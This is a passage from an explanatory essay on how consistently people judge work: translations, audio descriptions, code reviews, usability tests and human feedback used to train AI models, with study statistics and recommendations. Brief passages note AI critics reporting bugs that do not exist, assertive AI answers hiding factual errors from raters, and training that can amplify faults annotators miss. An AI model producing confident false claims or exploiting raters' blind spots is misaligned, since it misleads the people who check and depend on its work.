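Rating more sentences doesn't resolve disagreements that come from different priorities. When Popov and colleagues scored accuracy and fluency separately, the AI model Claude 3.5 came second of eight for accuracy and fifth for fluency, while the human translation came third for accuracy and first for fluency. Someone who cares mainly about accuracy would therefore rank Claude higher, and someone who cares mainly about fluency would rank the human translation higher. On overall scores, the study's three groups of annotators put the same three systems at the bottom in the same order. They ordered the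 other five differently, perhaps partly because they weighted accuracy and fluency differently.

### The same person on two occasions

*How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (Rios, Fischer and Ebling, 2026) measured whether people repeat their own judgements. Audio description tells blind and partially sighted viewers what is happening on screen. One professional describer for Italian and one for German judged human-written and AI-written descriptions of film clips. They gave each description one to five stars and tagged its errors from a list of 24 types. They judged some clips twice without knowing who had written the descriptions.

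| | Italian | German |
|---|---|---|
| Star ratings, kappa | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Error tags, shared tags divided by all distinct tags | 0.53 | 0.56 |

The describers seem to have been more consistent about quality than about errors, but the two rows use different measures. Unlike kappa, the tag measure does not correct for chance agreement, although two random selections from 24 tags would rarely match. It also gives lower figures than the overlap formula for listed faults.

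If agreement were the same on every clip, the overlap formula would turn 0.53 and 0.56 into 0.69 and 0.72, almost as high as the kappas for the star ratings. But agreement varied widely between clips, so the converted figures are probably nearer 0.6. Some of the gap remains, but it is much smaller than it first appears.

Ratings also had an advantage here because the descriptions differed so much in quality. Those written by people averaged 3.3 stars in Italian and 4.1 in German, while those by AI systems averaged between 1.8 and 2.4. Star ratings fell steadily as the number of error tags rose. A describer who tagged "wrong action" on one viewing and "missing name" on the next could still give two stars both times, which would count as perfect agreement on the rating and none on the errors.

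The describers were about as consistent on some definite errors as on the star ratings. Kappa was 0.66 to 0.74 for phrasing that sounded like English and 0.56 to 0.72 for ungrammatical or clumsy language, but only 0.29 for a poor description of a character and 0.04 for a gap in the context.

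## Do code reviewers find the same defects?

Programmers who check the same code independently often find different defects, even when anyone could prove a defect by running the program. They also disagree about quality. In one experiment, maintainers of three software projects rejected about a third of the changes those projects had already accepted.

In code review, one or more programmers read a colleague's proposed change to a program before it is merged. They look for mistakes, comment on the code and usually vote on whether to accept it, so they both find faults and judge whether the change is good enough.

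### What running the program can settle

Suppose a company lets employees buy extra days of holiday, and its program multiplies the number of days by a daily price. The program doesn't check that the number is positive, so an employee who asks to buy −5 days receives money instead of a bill. One reviewer might notice this and another might not, but once the first has pointed it out, they can confirm it by entering −5. Few faults in an essay or a grant proposal can be proven this way.

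Most defects that code reviewers report make the code harder to understand or change but don't affect what the program does. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009), in *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, classified more than 700 findings from nine reviews at a software company and 23 by groups of students. After they removed false alarms, 77% of the company's defects and 85% of the students' were of this kind, such as an uninformative name or a function in the wrong place. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* reports a similar split, with about three of these defects for every one that affected what the program did. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, Bird and Bacchelli found that programmers at Microsoft review code mainly to catch defects, but that their reviews are less about defects than they expect.

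The programmers in Mäntylä and Lassenius's study had tested their code before the review, which presumably removed many of the bugs that running it would reveal. Even so, people who think of code review as unusually objective are probably thinking of functional bugs, which made up about a quarter of the defects found in the study.

The other three-quarters isn't just taste. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment with two programs that did the same thing, but one had worse-organised code. Adding features to that one took 28% longer, and fixing errors took 36% longer. But Ana and Ben can't use an average like that to decide whether one particular function is in the wrong place.

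Reviewers do tend to accept one another's findings. The teams in this study dismissed roughly a tenth of them as false alarms, though an earlier study by Siy and Votta found 22%. This is only weak evidence of agreement, because the teams decided together in a meeting, and Mäntylä and Lassenius counted anything the team agreed on as a defect. The second researcher independently sorted 95 of the maintainability defects by type and chose the same label as the first for 82% of them (a kappa of 0.79), but these defects, like the Arabic spelling errors, had already been found.

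### One security hole and 146 reviewers

The holiday example comes from an experiment by Braz, Fregnan and colleagues in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*. They asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review a code change of about 140 lines. The code given to 66 of the reviewers failed to check for negative numbers. The code given to the other 80 allowed "SQL injection", in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for ordinary text. SQL injection is a textbook attack, while the attack using negative numbers has no famous example.

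After the first review, Braz and colleagues warned everyone that the code contained a security hole, without saying what or where it was, and let those who had missed it look again.

| | SQL injection | Negative number |
|---|---|---|
| Found it without a warning | 52 | 14 |
| Found it after the warning | 13 | 7 |
| Never found it | 15 | 45 |
| **Total** | 80 | 66 |

Two randomly paired reviewers who were given code with the SQL vulnerability would both find it or both miss it in the first review 54% of the time. For the negative-number vulnerability, which reviewers found less often, a pair would agree 66% of the time, but nearly always because both had missed it.

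The warning helped 13 of the 28 people who had missed the SQL hole, and many of them said they had needed a reminder to think about security. This fits the idea that people miss faults because their attention is elsewhere. But the warning helped only seven of the 52 who had missed the negative number. A rule can help two reviewers find the same defects only if both know it, and some reviewers also lacked the knowledge to recognise the hole in their code. One who missed the SQL hole wrote, "I didn't know that this was a vulnerability."

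Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main explanation. Braz and colleagues also planted an ordinary bug in the code, and 76 of the 146 reviewers found it. The researchers detected no link between finding this bug and finding the security hole, as we'd expect if different reviewers were looking for different things.

People hired to look for security holes also miss many of them. In one study from the Berkeley dissertation *Towards Evidence-Based Assessment of Factors Contributing to the Introduction and Detection*, 30 reviewers examined a web application with seven known holes, and none found all seven. Some did much better than others, but neither experience nor education predicted who would do well. Reviewers who reported more real holes also tended to report more false ones, so they may have differed partly in how sure they wanted to be before reporting something. Years of professional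 experience didn't predict success in Braz and colleagues' experiment either, although people who reviewed code more often were more successful.

### Estimating the defects that nobody found

Software engineers use the overlap between two reviewers' lists to estimate how many defects both reviewers missed. The method, called *capture-recapture*, comes from biologists who count wild animals. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first batch was probably about half of the population.

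Suppose Ana finds 12 defects in a program, Ben finds 10, and six are on both lists. Ben found half of Ana's defects, so he probably found about half of all the defects. Since he found 10, there should be about 20:

estimated total = Ana's defects × Ben's defects / defects found by both = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Ana and Ben have found 16 different defects between them, so about four remain.

The estimate assumes that the reviewers work independently and don't specialise. If they talk, their lists overlap more and the estimate comes out too low. If Ana looks only for security holes and Ben only for wrong calculations, their lists might share only one defect, and the formula would give 120.

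The assumption that causes the most trouble is that all the defects are equally easy to find. Suppose a program really has 30 defects. Ten are easy, and each reviewer has an 80% chance of finding each one. The other 20 are hard, and the chance is 10%. Each reviewer will find about ten defects, and they will have 6.6 in common:

estimated total = 10 × 10 / 6.6 = 15

Together, the reviewers found about 13 different defects. The formula suggests that only two remain, when about 17 actually remain. The reviewers' agreement is a respectable 0.66 by the overlap formula for listed faults, but that is because they found the same easy defects.

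*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested the accuracy of such estimates on data from experiments in which NASA software professionals separately inspected documents describing what a program should do. Each document had 15 to 29 known defects and at least six inspectors. The researchers formed every possible team of two to six inspectors and compared the estimates from each team's lists with the true number of defects.

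The estimates were usually too low. With three inspectors, the method that Briand and colleagues considered best for a team of that size typically fell short by 27%. Other methods were closer on average but sometimes far off, and one estimate was 15 times the true number. Briand and colleagues recommend at least four inspectors and a version of the formula that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. Journals and conferences that send each paper to two or three reviewers therefore can't learn much about how many errors remain from the overlap in what the reviewers find.

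(Inspectors may not need the formula. Briand and colleagues mention a study in which inspectors simply guessed what share of the defects they had found, and the median error was zero. Individual guesses could still be far off, since errors in opposite directions cancel out.)

An older version of the method relies on planted bugs. If testers find half of the planted bugs, they have presumably found about half of the real ones. Musa and others object, as Briand and colleagues report, that planted bugs are much easier to find than real ones. If this is also true of errors in research papers, journal reviewers may catch even fewer real errors than the experiments with planted errors suggest.

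### The evaluator effect

Usability testers watch people use software and list whatever causes them trouble. In *The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests* (Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, 1998), four evaluators watched the same four videotaped sessions. Between them they listed 93 problems, of which only 20% were on all four lists and 46% were on just one. The four radiologists who searched lung scans independently agreed somewhat more, with 34% of the nodules marked by all four and 41% by only one.

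These figures imply that each evaluator found roughly half of the 93 problems. If all the problems had been equally noticeable, fewer than 10% would have been on all four lists, and at most about a third would have been on only one. So some problems must have been obvious to everyone, while many others were hard to see. Capture-recapture gives falsely reassuring results in this situation.

The evaluators agreed more about severe problems, but only 41% of these were found by every evaluator, and 22% were found by just one. Translators likewise agreed more on major errors than on minor ones.

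*The evaluator effect* (2003) reviews 11 studies of three common ways to test usability, in which the average agreement between two evaluators ranged from 5% to 65%. MeasuringU's *Assessing Interrater Reliability in UX Research* explains that kappa didn't suit lists of discovered problems, so each figure is the percentage of all distinct problems found by either evaluator that both found. By the overlap formula for listed faults, the range is about 0.10 to 0.79.

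The effect also appeared among experienced evaluators and when people judged how severe the problems were. *The evaluator effect* attributes it to vague goals and procedures, and to criteria so loose that anything can count as a usability problem. Stricter criteria would probably help, but the SQL injection vulnerability met a very strict criterion and 28 of 80 reviewers still missed it at first. The review recommends using several evaluators, since nothing removes the effect completely.

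### Readable code and split votes

Programmers also disagree about how good code is. R-bloggers' *Agreement between code readability ratings given by students*, first published on the blog The Shape of Code (2012), analyses ratings of 100 short pieces of code. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.21 and 0.25 for first-year students, about 0.38 for second-years and about 0.45 for fourth-years. These figures overstate agreement because they leave out the pieces of code on which each year's ratings varied most, including nearly four-fifths of the pieces for first-years. The analysis set out to test whether students learn a shared idea of readable code, and the rise from year to year may mean that they do.

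Buse and Weimer (2010), in *Learning a Metric for Code Readability*, collected readability ratings from 120 people and built a formula that predicts them from simple features of the code. The formula predicted the ratings better than the average human did. A formula can do this without being very good, because if two people's ratings correlate at 0.4, one person's ratings will correlate with the average of a large group at only about 0.63.

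*Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2020) examined votes on real code changes in four projects from OpenStack and Qt, two large communities that develop free software. Reviewers can vote +1 or −1, and senior reviewers can also approve a change with +2 or block it with −2. Among changes with more than one vote, 15% to 37% received both positive and negative votes on the same version.

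Whether that is good agreement depends on how often reviewers vote against a change. In Nova, an OpenStack project, 32% of these changes had split votes. Two reviewers who each voted against a fifth of all changes at random would split just as often, and three or more would split more often, so we can't tell from this figure how much reviewers agree.

The votes aren't independent either, because reviewers can see what others have said. In 70% of the split cases, the positive vote came first. Hirao and colleagues suggest that some reviewers feel pressure to object before a change is accepted. Reviewers also often vote against a change to request fixes, since programmers can revise and resubmit it. Changes with equally strong votes for and against were eventually accepted 71% of the time.

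Some objections had nothing to do with a fault in the code. Among changes that failed, those that had strongly split reviewers more often failed for outside reasons, such as release plans or somebody else working on the same problem. A programmer can block a change without thinking it is badly written, just as the grant reviewers voted against "very good" proposals.

### Would a maintainer accept the change?

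Programmers now submit many code changes written by AI systems, so researchers have begun to compare their acceptance rates with those of human-written changes. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) found that projects accepted 57% of AI-written changes meant to make programs faster, compared with 65% of human-written ones. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) cites a similar gap for AI-written changes in general.

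These records are a poor measure of what reviewers think. The median time to acceptance was 0.03 hours, or less than two minutes, for AI-written changes and 2.65 hours for human-written ones. Few people could review a change properly in less than two minutes, so in many cases the programmer who requested the change from the AI system probably accepted it without a proper review.

Knowing who wrote the code can also affect the verdict. In a survey for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), reviewers said they would be less willing to accept a change without further explanation if AI had written it than if a human had, even for routine work and even when both had passed automatic checks. They may have good reasons, such as not being able to assume that the author understands the code, but two reviewers could therefore agree to reject a change because of its author.

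METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) avoided both problems. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, recruited four maintainers from three open-source projects. Maintainers decide which changes go into a project's code. The four reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them. The changes came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI models try to fix real past problems in software projects and automatic tests check the results.

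The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had really accepted. They would have accepted only 68% of them. For AI-written changes that passed the tests, the figure was between a third and a half. (The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so current models would probably do better.)

The 68% is one of the few measures of how consistently maintainers recognise good work. It may understate their consistency, because a project's standards can change over time and the maintainers didn't have their usual automatic checks. They also rated about 85% of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. METR interprets this as a sign that the last step to acceptance is partly subjective.

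The maintainers were much more consistent about code that didn't work. METR gave them 31 AI-written changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and they approved a change for only one of those problems. However, the gap between 26 out of 27 and 68% exaggerates how much better they were at recognising bad code than good. They also turned down at least half of the AI-written changes that passed, so they would probably have rejected 14 or more of the 27 anyway, for reasons such as poor style. They clearly did better than that, which gives some support to the idea that people judge failures more reliably than quality.

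METR used the 68% to correct for inconsistency. If maintainers accept 34% of a model's changes, METR divides by 0.68 and reports 50%. The 68% comes from only 47 human changes, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, which would put the corrected figure between 43% and 63%. The correction also assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good changes but never accept bad ones. If they accepted even a tenth of the bad ones, the share of good changes in this example would be about 41%.

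METR didn't have two maintainers review the same change, so the study can't show whether they would have given the same reasons for a rejection. Their reasons included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program and failure to fix the original problem. In the last case, the maintainer judged that the code didn't work even though it had passed the tests.

The tests aren't always right. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers often write tests for one particular solution, so the tests can reject other solutions that work. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are flawed. Tests can also miss bugs, because they try only the cases somebody thought of. The holiday program will pass a test that never tries a negative number, and 45 of the 66 reviewers also noticed nothing wrong with it.

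## When people judge AI answers, do they agree more on failures or on preferences?

People agree more on whether an AI system's answer is harmful than on which of two answers is better, but much of that gap could be because the answers they compare are so similar. There is little sign that people agree more on other kinds of failure than on quality. Annotators agree about as much on how helpful an answer is as on how correct it is, and doctors who check answers against written criteria agree no more than the NeurIPS committees did on which papers to accept.

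### How a preference becomes a score

Companies that train chatbots often show annotators two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They use the choices to train a *reward model*, a second AI model that gives any answer a score. The usual formula, named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry, is a close relative of Thurstone's:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

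If two answers have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being the annotator's choice. The higher-scoring answer's chance rises to 73% with a one-point gap and 88% with a two-point gap. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as likely as possible. The company then trains the chatbot to write answers that get high scores.

Disagreement between annotators therefore narrows the gap between the two answers' scores. If three-quarters of them prefer answer A, the best-fitting gap is 1.1 points. If they split evenly, the gap is zero, whether half of them overlooked an error or they care about different things. The formula also uses only the gap between the two scores, so two excellent answers can get the same scores as two dangerous ones, because nobody has recorded whether the answers were acceptable.

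Annotators for OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project ranked several answers by preference and also judged each one on criteria such as toxicity and made-up facts (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025, *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*). The project trained its reward model on the preference rankings, and most later projects have used only choices between two answers.

Early agreement figures were modest. Gooding and Mansoor (2023) report in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that annotators chose the same summary 72% of the time in a collection that Stiennon and colleagues published in 2020. With two options, that is a kappa of about 0.44. Gooding and Mansoor also report that the AI company Anthropic found poor agreement between its researchers and its crowd workers in 2022.

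### Scoring and comparing the same answers

Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 annotators from a graduate computer science course judge 720 conversations from Anthropic's dataset, each with two possible answers. Two annotators judged each conversation, each in two ways at different times. They rated each answer alone from 1 to 5, and they compared the two answers and said which was better, if either, and by how much. The researchers also turned the separate ratings into choices by checking which answer each annotator had rated higher.

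| | Rated separately | Compared directly |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on scores, weighted kappa | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Same choice (A, B or neither) | 54% | 59% |
| Agreement on choices, weighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 |

(Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. In the first row, the score for a direct comparison is how much better one answer was.)

Neither method produced clearly better agreement. The separate ratings had a small advantage in the first row, because answers to 720 different requests probably vary more than two answers to the same request. The choice implied by an annotator's own ratings matched their direct choice only 60% of the time, about as often as two annotators' direct choices matched. Annotators were told to judge "quality" without a definition, so some may have changed their minds about what it meant.

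That experiment compared two ways of judging quality and had no separate question about faults. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) came closer by having annotators score answers on five qualities. At first, weighted kappa was 0.47 for both correctness and helpfulness. The annotators also said which of two answers they preferred, and *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) later reported a kappa of 0.49 for those preferences before any filtering.

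If errors were easier to agree on than quality, annotators should have agreed most on correctness. But they only had to rate correctness, not point to errors. Correctness and helpfulness scores also had a correlation of 0.94 in the finished dataset, so annotators may have been making nearly the same judgement twice.

Kappa for coherence was much lower, at 0.17, although incoherent answers seem easy to recognise. This is another case of range restriction, because nearly all the answers were coherent, with an average score of 3.64 out of 4, and the coherence scores were only about half as spread out as those for helpfulness.

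### What happens when researchers discard disagreements

Agreement figures published with preference data are often far higher than 0.49 because researchers remove disagreements before calculating agreement. For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, three to five annotators compared each pair of answers, using six options from "Response 1 is much better" (−3) to "Response 2 is much better" (3), with no tie option. Wang and colleagues kept the three most similar verdicts on each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those differed by more than two points. This raised kappa to 0.84. They then dropped another 22% that had no clear winner, which raised it to 0.88.

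Random guesses would do nearly as well after the same treatment. If three annotators picked among the six options at random, only a quarter of the pairs would remain, but all three would favour the same answer on each of those pairs, and weighted kappa would be 0.86. With five annotators, most of the pairs would remain, because at least three of the five must favour the same answer.

The filtering may still be sensible for training, but it makes the 0.88 almost useless as a measure of how well people agree, so the unfiltered 0.49 is the relevant figure. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a later collection of 40,476 pairs that includes programming, science and several languages, reports a kappa of 0.89. That is so close to its predecessor's 0.88 that it was probably also calculated after filtering. Dsouza and Kovatchev got a similar jump, from 0.43 to 0.72, by dropping the roughly 13% of comparisons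 on which their annotators disagreed most.

### Harmful, or more harmful than the other one

In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) had more than 70 crowd workers judge an AI model's answers to questions meant to provoke harmful replies. The workers first checked each answer against 14 types of harm, such as violence and theft, and labelled it safe or unsafe. They then ranked the answers to each question twice, once by harmlessness and once by helpfulness. The paper reports raw agreement, and the last column shows this converted to kappa, assuming the rankings had no ties.

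| Judgement | Agreement | By chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the answer safe or unsafe? (55% unsafe) | 82% | 51% | 0.63 |
| Which answer is less harmful? | 61% | 50% | 0.22 |
| Which answer is more helpful? | 62% | 50% | 0.25 |

The first and third rows are some of the best evidence that people agree more on failures than on preferences. The second row complicates this because it also concerns harm, yet the crowd workers agreed no more on it than on helpfulness. Agreement differs most between labelling one answer and ranking several, whatever the subject.

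Ranking may have been harder because two answers to the same question tend to be alike. The crowd workers could see the safety labels, and the rules required them to rank any safe answer above any unsafe one. If they all saw the same labels and followed the rule, they would have agreed on every pair that mixed a safe answer with an unsafe one. Because overall agreement was 61%, at most about 22% of the pairs could then have been mixed. If the researchers had paired answers from the whole dataset at random, 49% of the pairs would have been mixed.

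The similarity of the answers could account for the entire difference. If impressions of harm follow a bell curve, two people who agree 82% of the time on whether an answer is in the more harmful half will also agree 82% of the time on which of two randomly chosen answers is more harmful. So the crowd workers might have ranked harm as reliably as they labelled it if the answers had differed more.

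*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a related dataset, includes two answers to a question about stealing government secrets. Both recommend deceptive emails, and both are labeled "unsafe" and "severe harm". The annotator still had to say which was less harmful.

In such cases, the preferred answer can be a failure too. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used an AI model to check about 43,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, and the model flagged 82% of the preferred answers as unsafe. Only 16% of the pairs had a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one. The same check on Anthropic's older data found the reverse problem, with 87% of the rejected answers rated safe. A reward model trained only on the preferences cannot distinguish these situations.

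PKU-SafeRLHF also reports that crowd workers agreed with various checkers 84% to 85% of the time. These figures are weak evidence of independent agreement, because the workers saw labels suggested by GPT-4 and the team sent back batches of work that fell below 80% or 85% at inspection. The figures also don't separate safety labels from severity or preferences.

Indirect evidence suggests that the severity labels are less consistent. A classifier that Ji and colleagues trained on the data reproduced the safe-or-unsafe label 93% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 85% when it also had to choose between minor, moderate and severe harm. It identified only 47% of the answers labelled as minor harm. Annotators may have disagreed about what counts as minor harm, though a classifier can also perform poorly on a category simply because it is rare.

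### Why annotators disagree

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, asked three annotators to relabel 160 pairs from Anthropic's dataset and explain their choices. Unlike the original annotators, they could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad". Agreement was fair to moderate, and higher for pairs meant to test harmlessness than for those meant to test helpfulness. Yeh and colleagues think this may be because the annotators often agreed that both answers were bad. If so, they agreed on a judgement that an ordinary preference question would not have let them give.

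The explanations showed why the annotators disagreed. In groups of pairs with low agreement, they applied different thresholds for the same criterion in 37% of the disputed cases, used different criteria in 29%, and faced a question that depended on personal taste in 28%. Only 2% were plain mistakes. This is what we would expect if people mostly see the same things in an answer but weigh them differently, as Ana and Ben did with the street-lamp reports.

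Mistakes were much more common in another group, the 7% of the dataset where eight reward models had all scored the original annotator's choice lower than the alternative. When the new annotators also rejected that choice, Yeh and colleagues attributed 64% of the cases to a plain mistake by the original annotator. They had picked out these pairs because the labels looked wrong, so the figure is weak evidence about the whole dataset. Writing an explanation may also have made the new annotators more careful than people who label thousands of pairs.

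### Agreement depends on how far apart the answers are

Gooding and Mansoor report that when researchers in Stiennon and colleagues' study compared pairs of summaries, they agreed about 65% of the time if both summaries came from the same AI system, and about 80% if one came from a weaker system and the other from a person. The corresponding kappas are about 0.30 and 0.60.

Agreement varies even more between individual pairs. On one pair of summaries about a road trip, 22 votes split evenly, while on another pair all 22 went to the same summary. Choosing more pairs like the second would raise the reported agreement on preferences. On the easier pairs, the researchers' agreement was 80%, almost as high as the crowd workers' 82% agreement on whether an answer was safe.

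When the researchers discussed the summaries, agreement rose to about 95%. Some may have noticed errors they had missed, and others may just have given in.

Direct comparison can reveal differences that are too small to show on a five-point scale. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs whose helpfulness scores were tied. Preferences and score differences otherwise matched closely, with a correlation of 0.90, compared with 0.55 in Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment. The higher figure comes from filtered averages of several people's judgments. These people rated and compared the answers in the same sitting, so they could easily keep their scores and preferences consistent.

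Gooding and Mansoor also warn against seeking high agreement for its own sake, since reward models may learn little from the easiest pairs. They trained four reward models on 2,000 pairs each. The model trained on the most disputed pairs was the least accurate, but the most accurate model was trained on a mix of easy and disputed pairs rather than on the pairs with the highest agreement.

### When agreement rises and kappa falls

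*FFE-HALLU* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026) tested AI models on real Persian idioms. In one task, a model had to give the Persian equivalent of an English idiom. Two native speakers labelled each answer correct, a real idiom with the wrong meaning, or made up (including word-for-word translations). They agreed more often about Qwen3, whose answers were nearly all made up, than about GPT-4.1, whose answers were usually correct. However, kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance, was lower for Qwen3.

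| | GPT-4.1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 65% | 4.5% |
| Real idiom, wrong meaning | 10% | 1.5% |
| Made up | 25% | 94% |
| **Agreement between the annotators** | 90% | 96% |
| Agreement by chance at these rates | 50% | 89% |
| **Kappa reported** | 0.80 | 0.58 |

Chance agreement for Qwen3 is so high that the annotators had little room to improve on it, and their agreement covered a bit more than half of the distance between chance and perfect agreement. That distance was much larger for GPT-4.1, and they covered about four-fifths of it.

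When one annotator said that Qwen3 had made up an idiom, the other agreed about 98% of the time, but when one said that an idiom was real, the other agreed only about two-thirds of the time. Hosseini and colleagues say raw agreement is higher because obvious inventions are easy to recognise, while better models produce more borderline cases. That may be true, but the base rates alone would produce most of the difference. The low kappa is also uncertain because it depends on only about a dozen answers that weren't made up.

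The study's other result of this kind comes from a task in which the models had to supply an idiom from its meaning. The annotators agreed on 91.5% of GPT-4.1's answers, with a kappa of 0.84, and on 94% of Qwen3's, with a kappa of 0.58. Base rates can't explain Qwen3's lower kappa, because only about 70% of its answers were made up. At that rate, 94% agreement should have given a kappa of about 0.87, so at least one of the published figures is probably wrong.

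### A confident tone hides errors

Fault labels can be biased in the same way as preferences. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowd workers check 900 answers for ten types of error, and another group rate the quality of the same answers from 1 to 5. Agreement on the errors, measured with Gwet's AC1, ranged from 0.64 for factual errors, which take effort to check, to 0.94 for refusals of reasonable requests, which are obvious.

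AC1 tends to be high when one verdict dominates, as it was in the breast MRI study. An AC1 of 0.64 is therefore hard to judge without knowing how often the crowd workers marked factual errors.

Refusals lowered the quality ratings most. Factual errors and misreported details from the request lowered them much less, so Hosking and colleagues conclude that a single preference score can hide these failures. Some of this weak effect may come from noise, since people agreed least about factual errors and inconsistent labels make any relationship look weaker. The effect would also be weak if raters never checked the facts.

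To test whether the crowd workers were paying attention, the researchers included some answers that belonged to a different request. The workers rated these below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time. But they also marked them as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions, even though neither depends on what the user asked. Their poor overall impression of these answers had affected their judgement of specific faults, as it did for the reviewers in Mahoney's experiment.

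In a second experiment, the researchers instructed AI models to answer either cautiously or assertively, then carefully checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. Crowd workers noticed too few factual errors overall, and they missed more when the tone was assertive. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer.

The researchers knew what they were testing, so their own labels aren't a neutral standard. Still, measuring agreement would not reveal a bias that most annotators share. Asking for preferences would not avoid the problem, since assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68.

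### Doctors with a list of criteria

Instead of asking people which answer is better, some developers now ask them to judge answers against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria, one criterion at a time. Deciding whether an answer meets a criterion is similar to checking it for faults. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes one example, OpenAI's HealthBench, which has 5,000 health conversations and criteria written with the help of 262 physicians from 60 countries.

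*MeditronFO* (2026) reports how well physicians agree on 34 of the broader criteria. Between two and five physicians made each of 29,511 judgements, and the study compared each physician's verdicts with those of the others. The score, called macro F1, was 0.672. It is the average of positive and negative agreement, so the rule that linked agreement on a verdict to its base rate also applies here. If physicians say "met" equally often:

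macro F1 = (1 + kappa) / 2

Guessing gives 0.5 whatever the base rate, so 0.672 implies a kappa of about 0.34. That is much lower than the 0.63 for whether an answer is safe. It is also lower than the unfiltered HelpSteer2 figures for helpfulness and preferences, although those include credit for near misses.

Raw agreement among the physicians was probably much higher. In results published by OpenAI, AI models met between 83% and 93% of these criteria. If the answers in the physicians' sample met 85% of them, two physicians would have given the same verdict about 83% of the time. But when one physician said that an answer failed a criterion, another would have agreed only about 44% of the time. Even when a written criterion makes clear what to look for, people can disagree about how much is enough to meet it.

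An AI grader, Gemma 4, scored 0.698 for agreement with the same physicians, slightly higher than the physicians scored with one another. But AI graders using the same rubric still differed in strictness. Gemma 4 gave one model's answers 6.9 points more out of 100 than OpenAI's grader did on the full test, but 6.4 points fewer on the broad criteria.

### Planted bugs and bugs that somebody noticed

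In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) studied fault finding among the contractors who helped train OpenAI's ChatGPT. They trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to critique AI-written code, and compared it with contractors on two sets of bugs. Contractors had planted the first set in otherwise ordinary answers, and the second consisted of real AI mistakes that an earlier annotator had noticed.

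The planted bugs here were harder to find than the naturally occurring ones, although software engineers have objected that planted bugs are easier. The contractors who planted them had to check that an AI critic missed each bug at least once in three attempts. The naturally occurring bugs were easier for people because a person had already found them. So neither set shows how many of an AI system's ordinary mistakes people catch.

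A second contractor caught far fewer planted bugs than the AI critics did. These contractors typically had five years' experience with the programming language and about 50 minutes per task. McAleese and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to contractors making fewer comments, then to their limited knowledge of particular software, and last to the difficulty of some bugs. Contractors preferred AI-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time for naturally occurring bugs and more than 80% of the time for planted ones.

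The AI critics also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques, often by deleting comments, caught more of the real problems than contractors working alone and reported fewer false ones than the AI alone. GPT-4 is far behind current models, so a comparison of human and AI reviewers would probably give different results today.

The contractors who judged the critiques agreed more when they had a description of a known bug than when the code hadn't been tampered with. One reason is that a description turns part of the task into fault checking, since a critique either mentions the bug or doesn't. A known bug also widens the quality gap between critiques that catch it and those that miss it, which would raise agreement even on a plain ranking.

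CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training answers that annotators had rated "flawless". Most of those answers contained no code, although McAleese and colleagues had trained CriticGPT to criticise code.

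## How should human feedback for AI training be collected and used?

Developers should probably collect fault reports and preferences separately. Several people or AI systems would search each answer for faults, other people would check the reported faults, and annotators would rank only the answers that are good enough to use. Some evidence supports most of these steps, but nobody seems to have compared the whole process with simply asking people which answer they prefer. Neither approach protects against faults that most annotators miss, and training can make those faults more common.

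### Separating the jobs

Several people should search for faults independently, because each will miss some that others find. AI critics should search too. An AI reviewer raises about as many of a human reviewer's criticisms as a second human does, and contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments caught more bugs than those who worked alone. Experiments support this step better than any of the others.

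People other than the searchers should then check each reported fault. In one study, translators who reviewed error marks left some planted false marks in place, apparently out of deference. Checkers therefore shouldn't know who reported a fault or how many others agreed. It should also help if searchers say how to confirm each fault, for example by naming an input that makes a program fail. Both precautions are inferences that the translation study didn't test.

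Annotators should judge severity separately, because people who agree that a fault is real often disagree about how much it matters. They could compare each fault with written examples, such as a misspelt street name for "minor" and a wrong total that changes the council's decision for "major". The case for written examples also rests mainly on argument rather than direct evidence. Experts and an AI system agreed fairly well on which mistakes in published AI papers were substantive, using a precise definition, but the researchers didn't compare it with a vaguer one.

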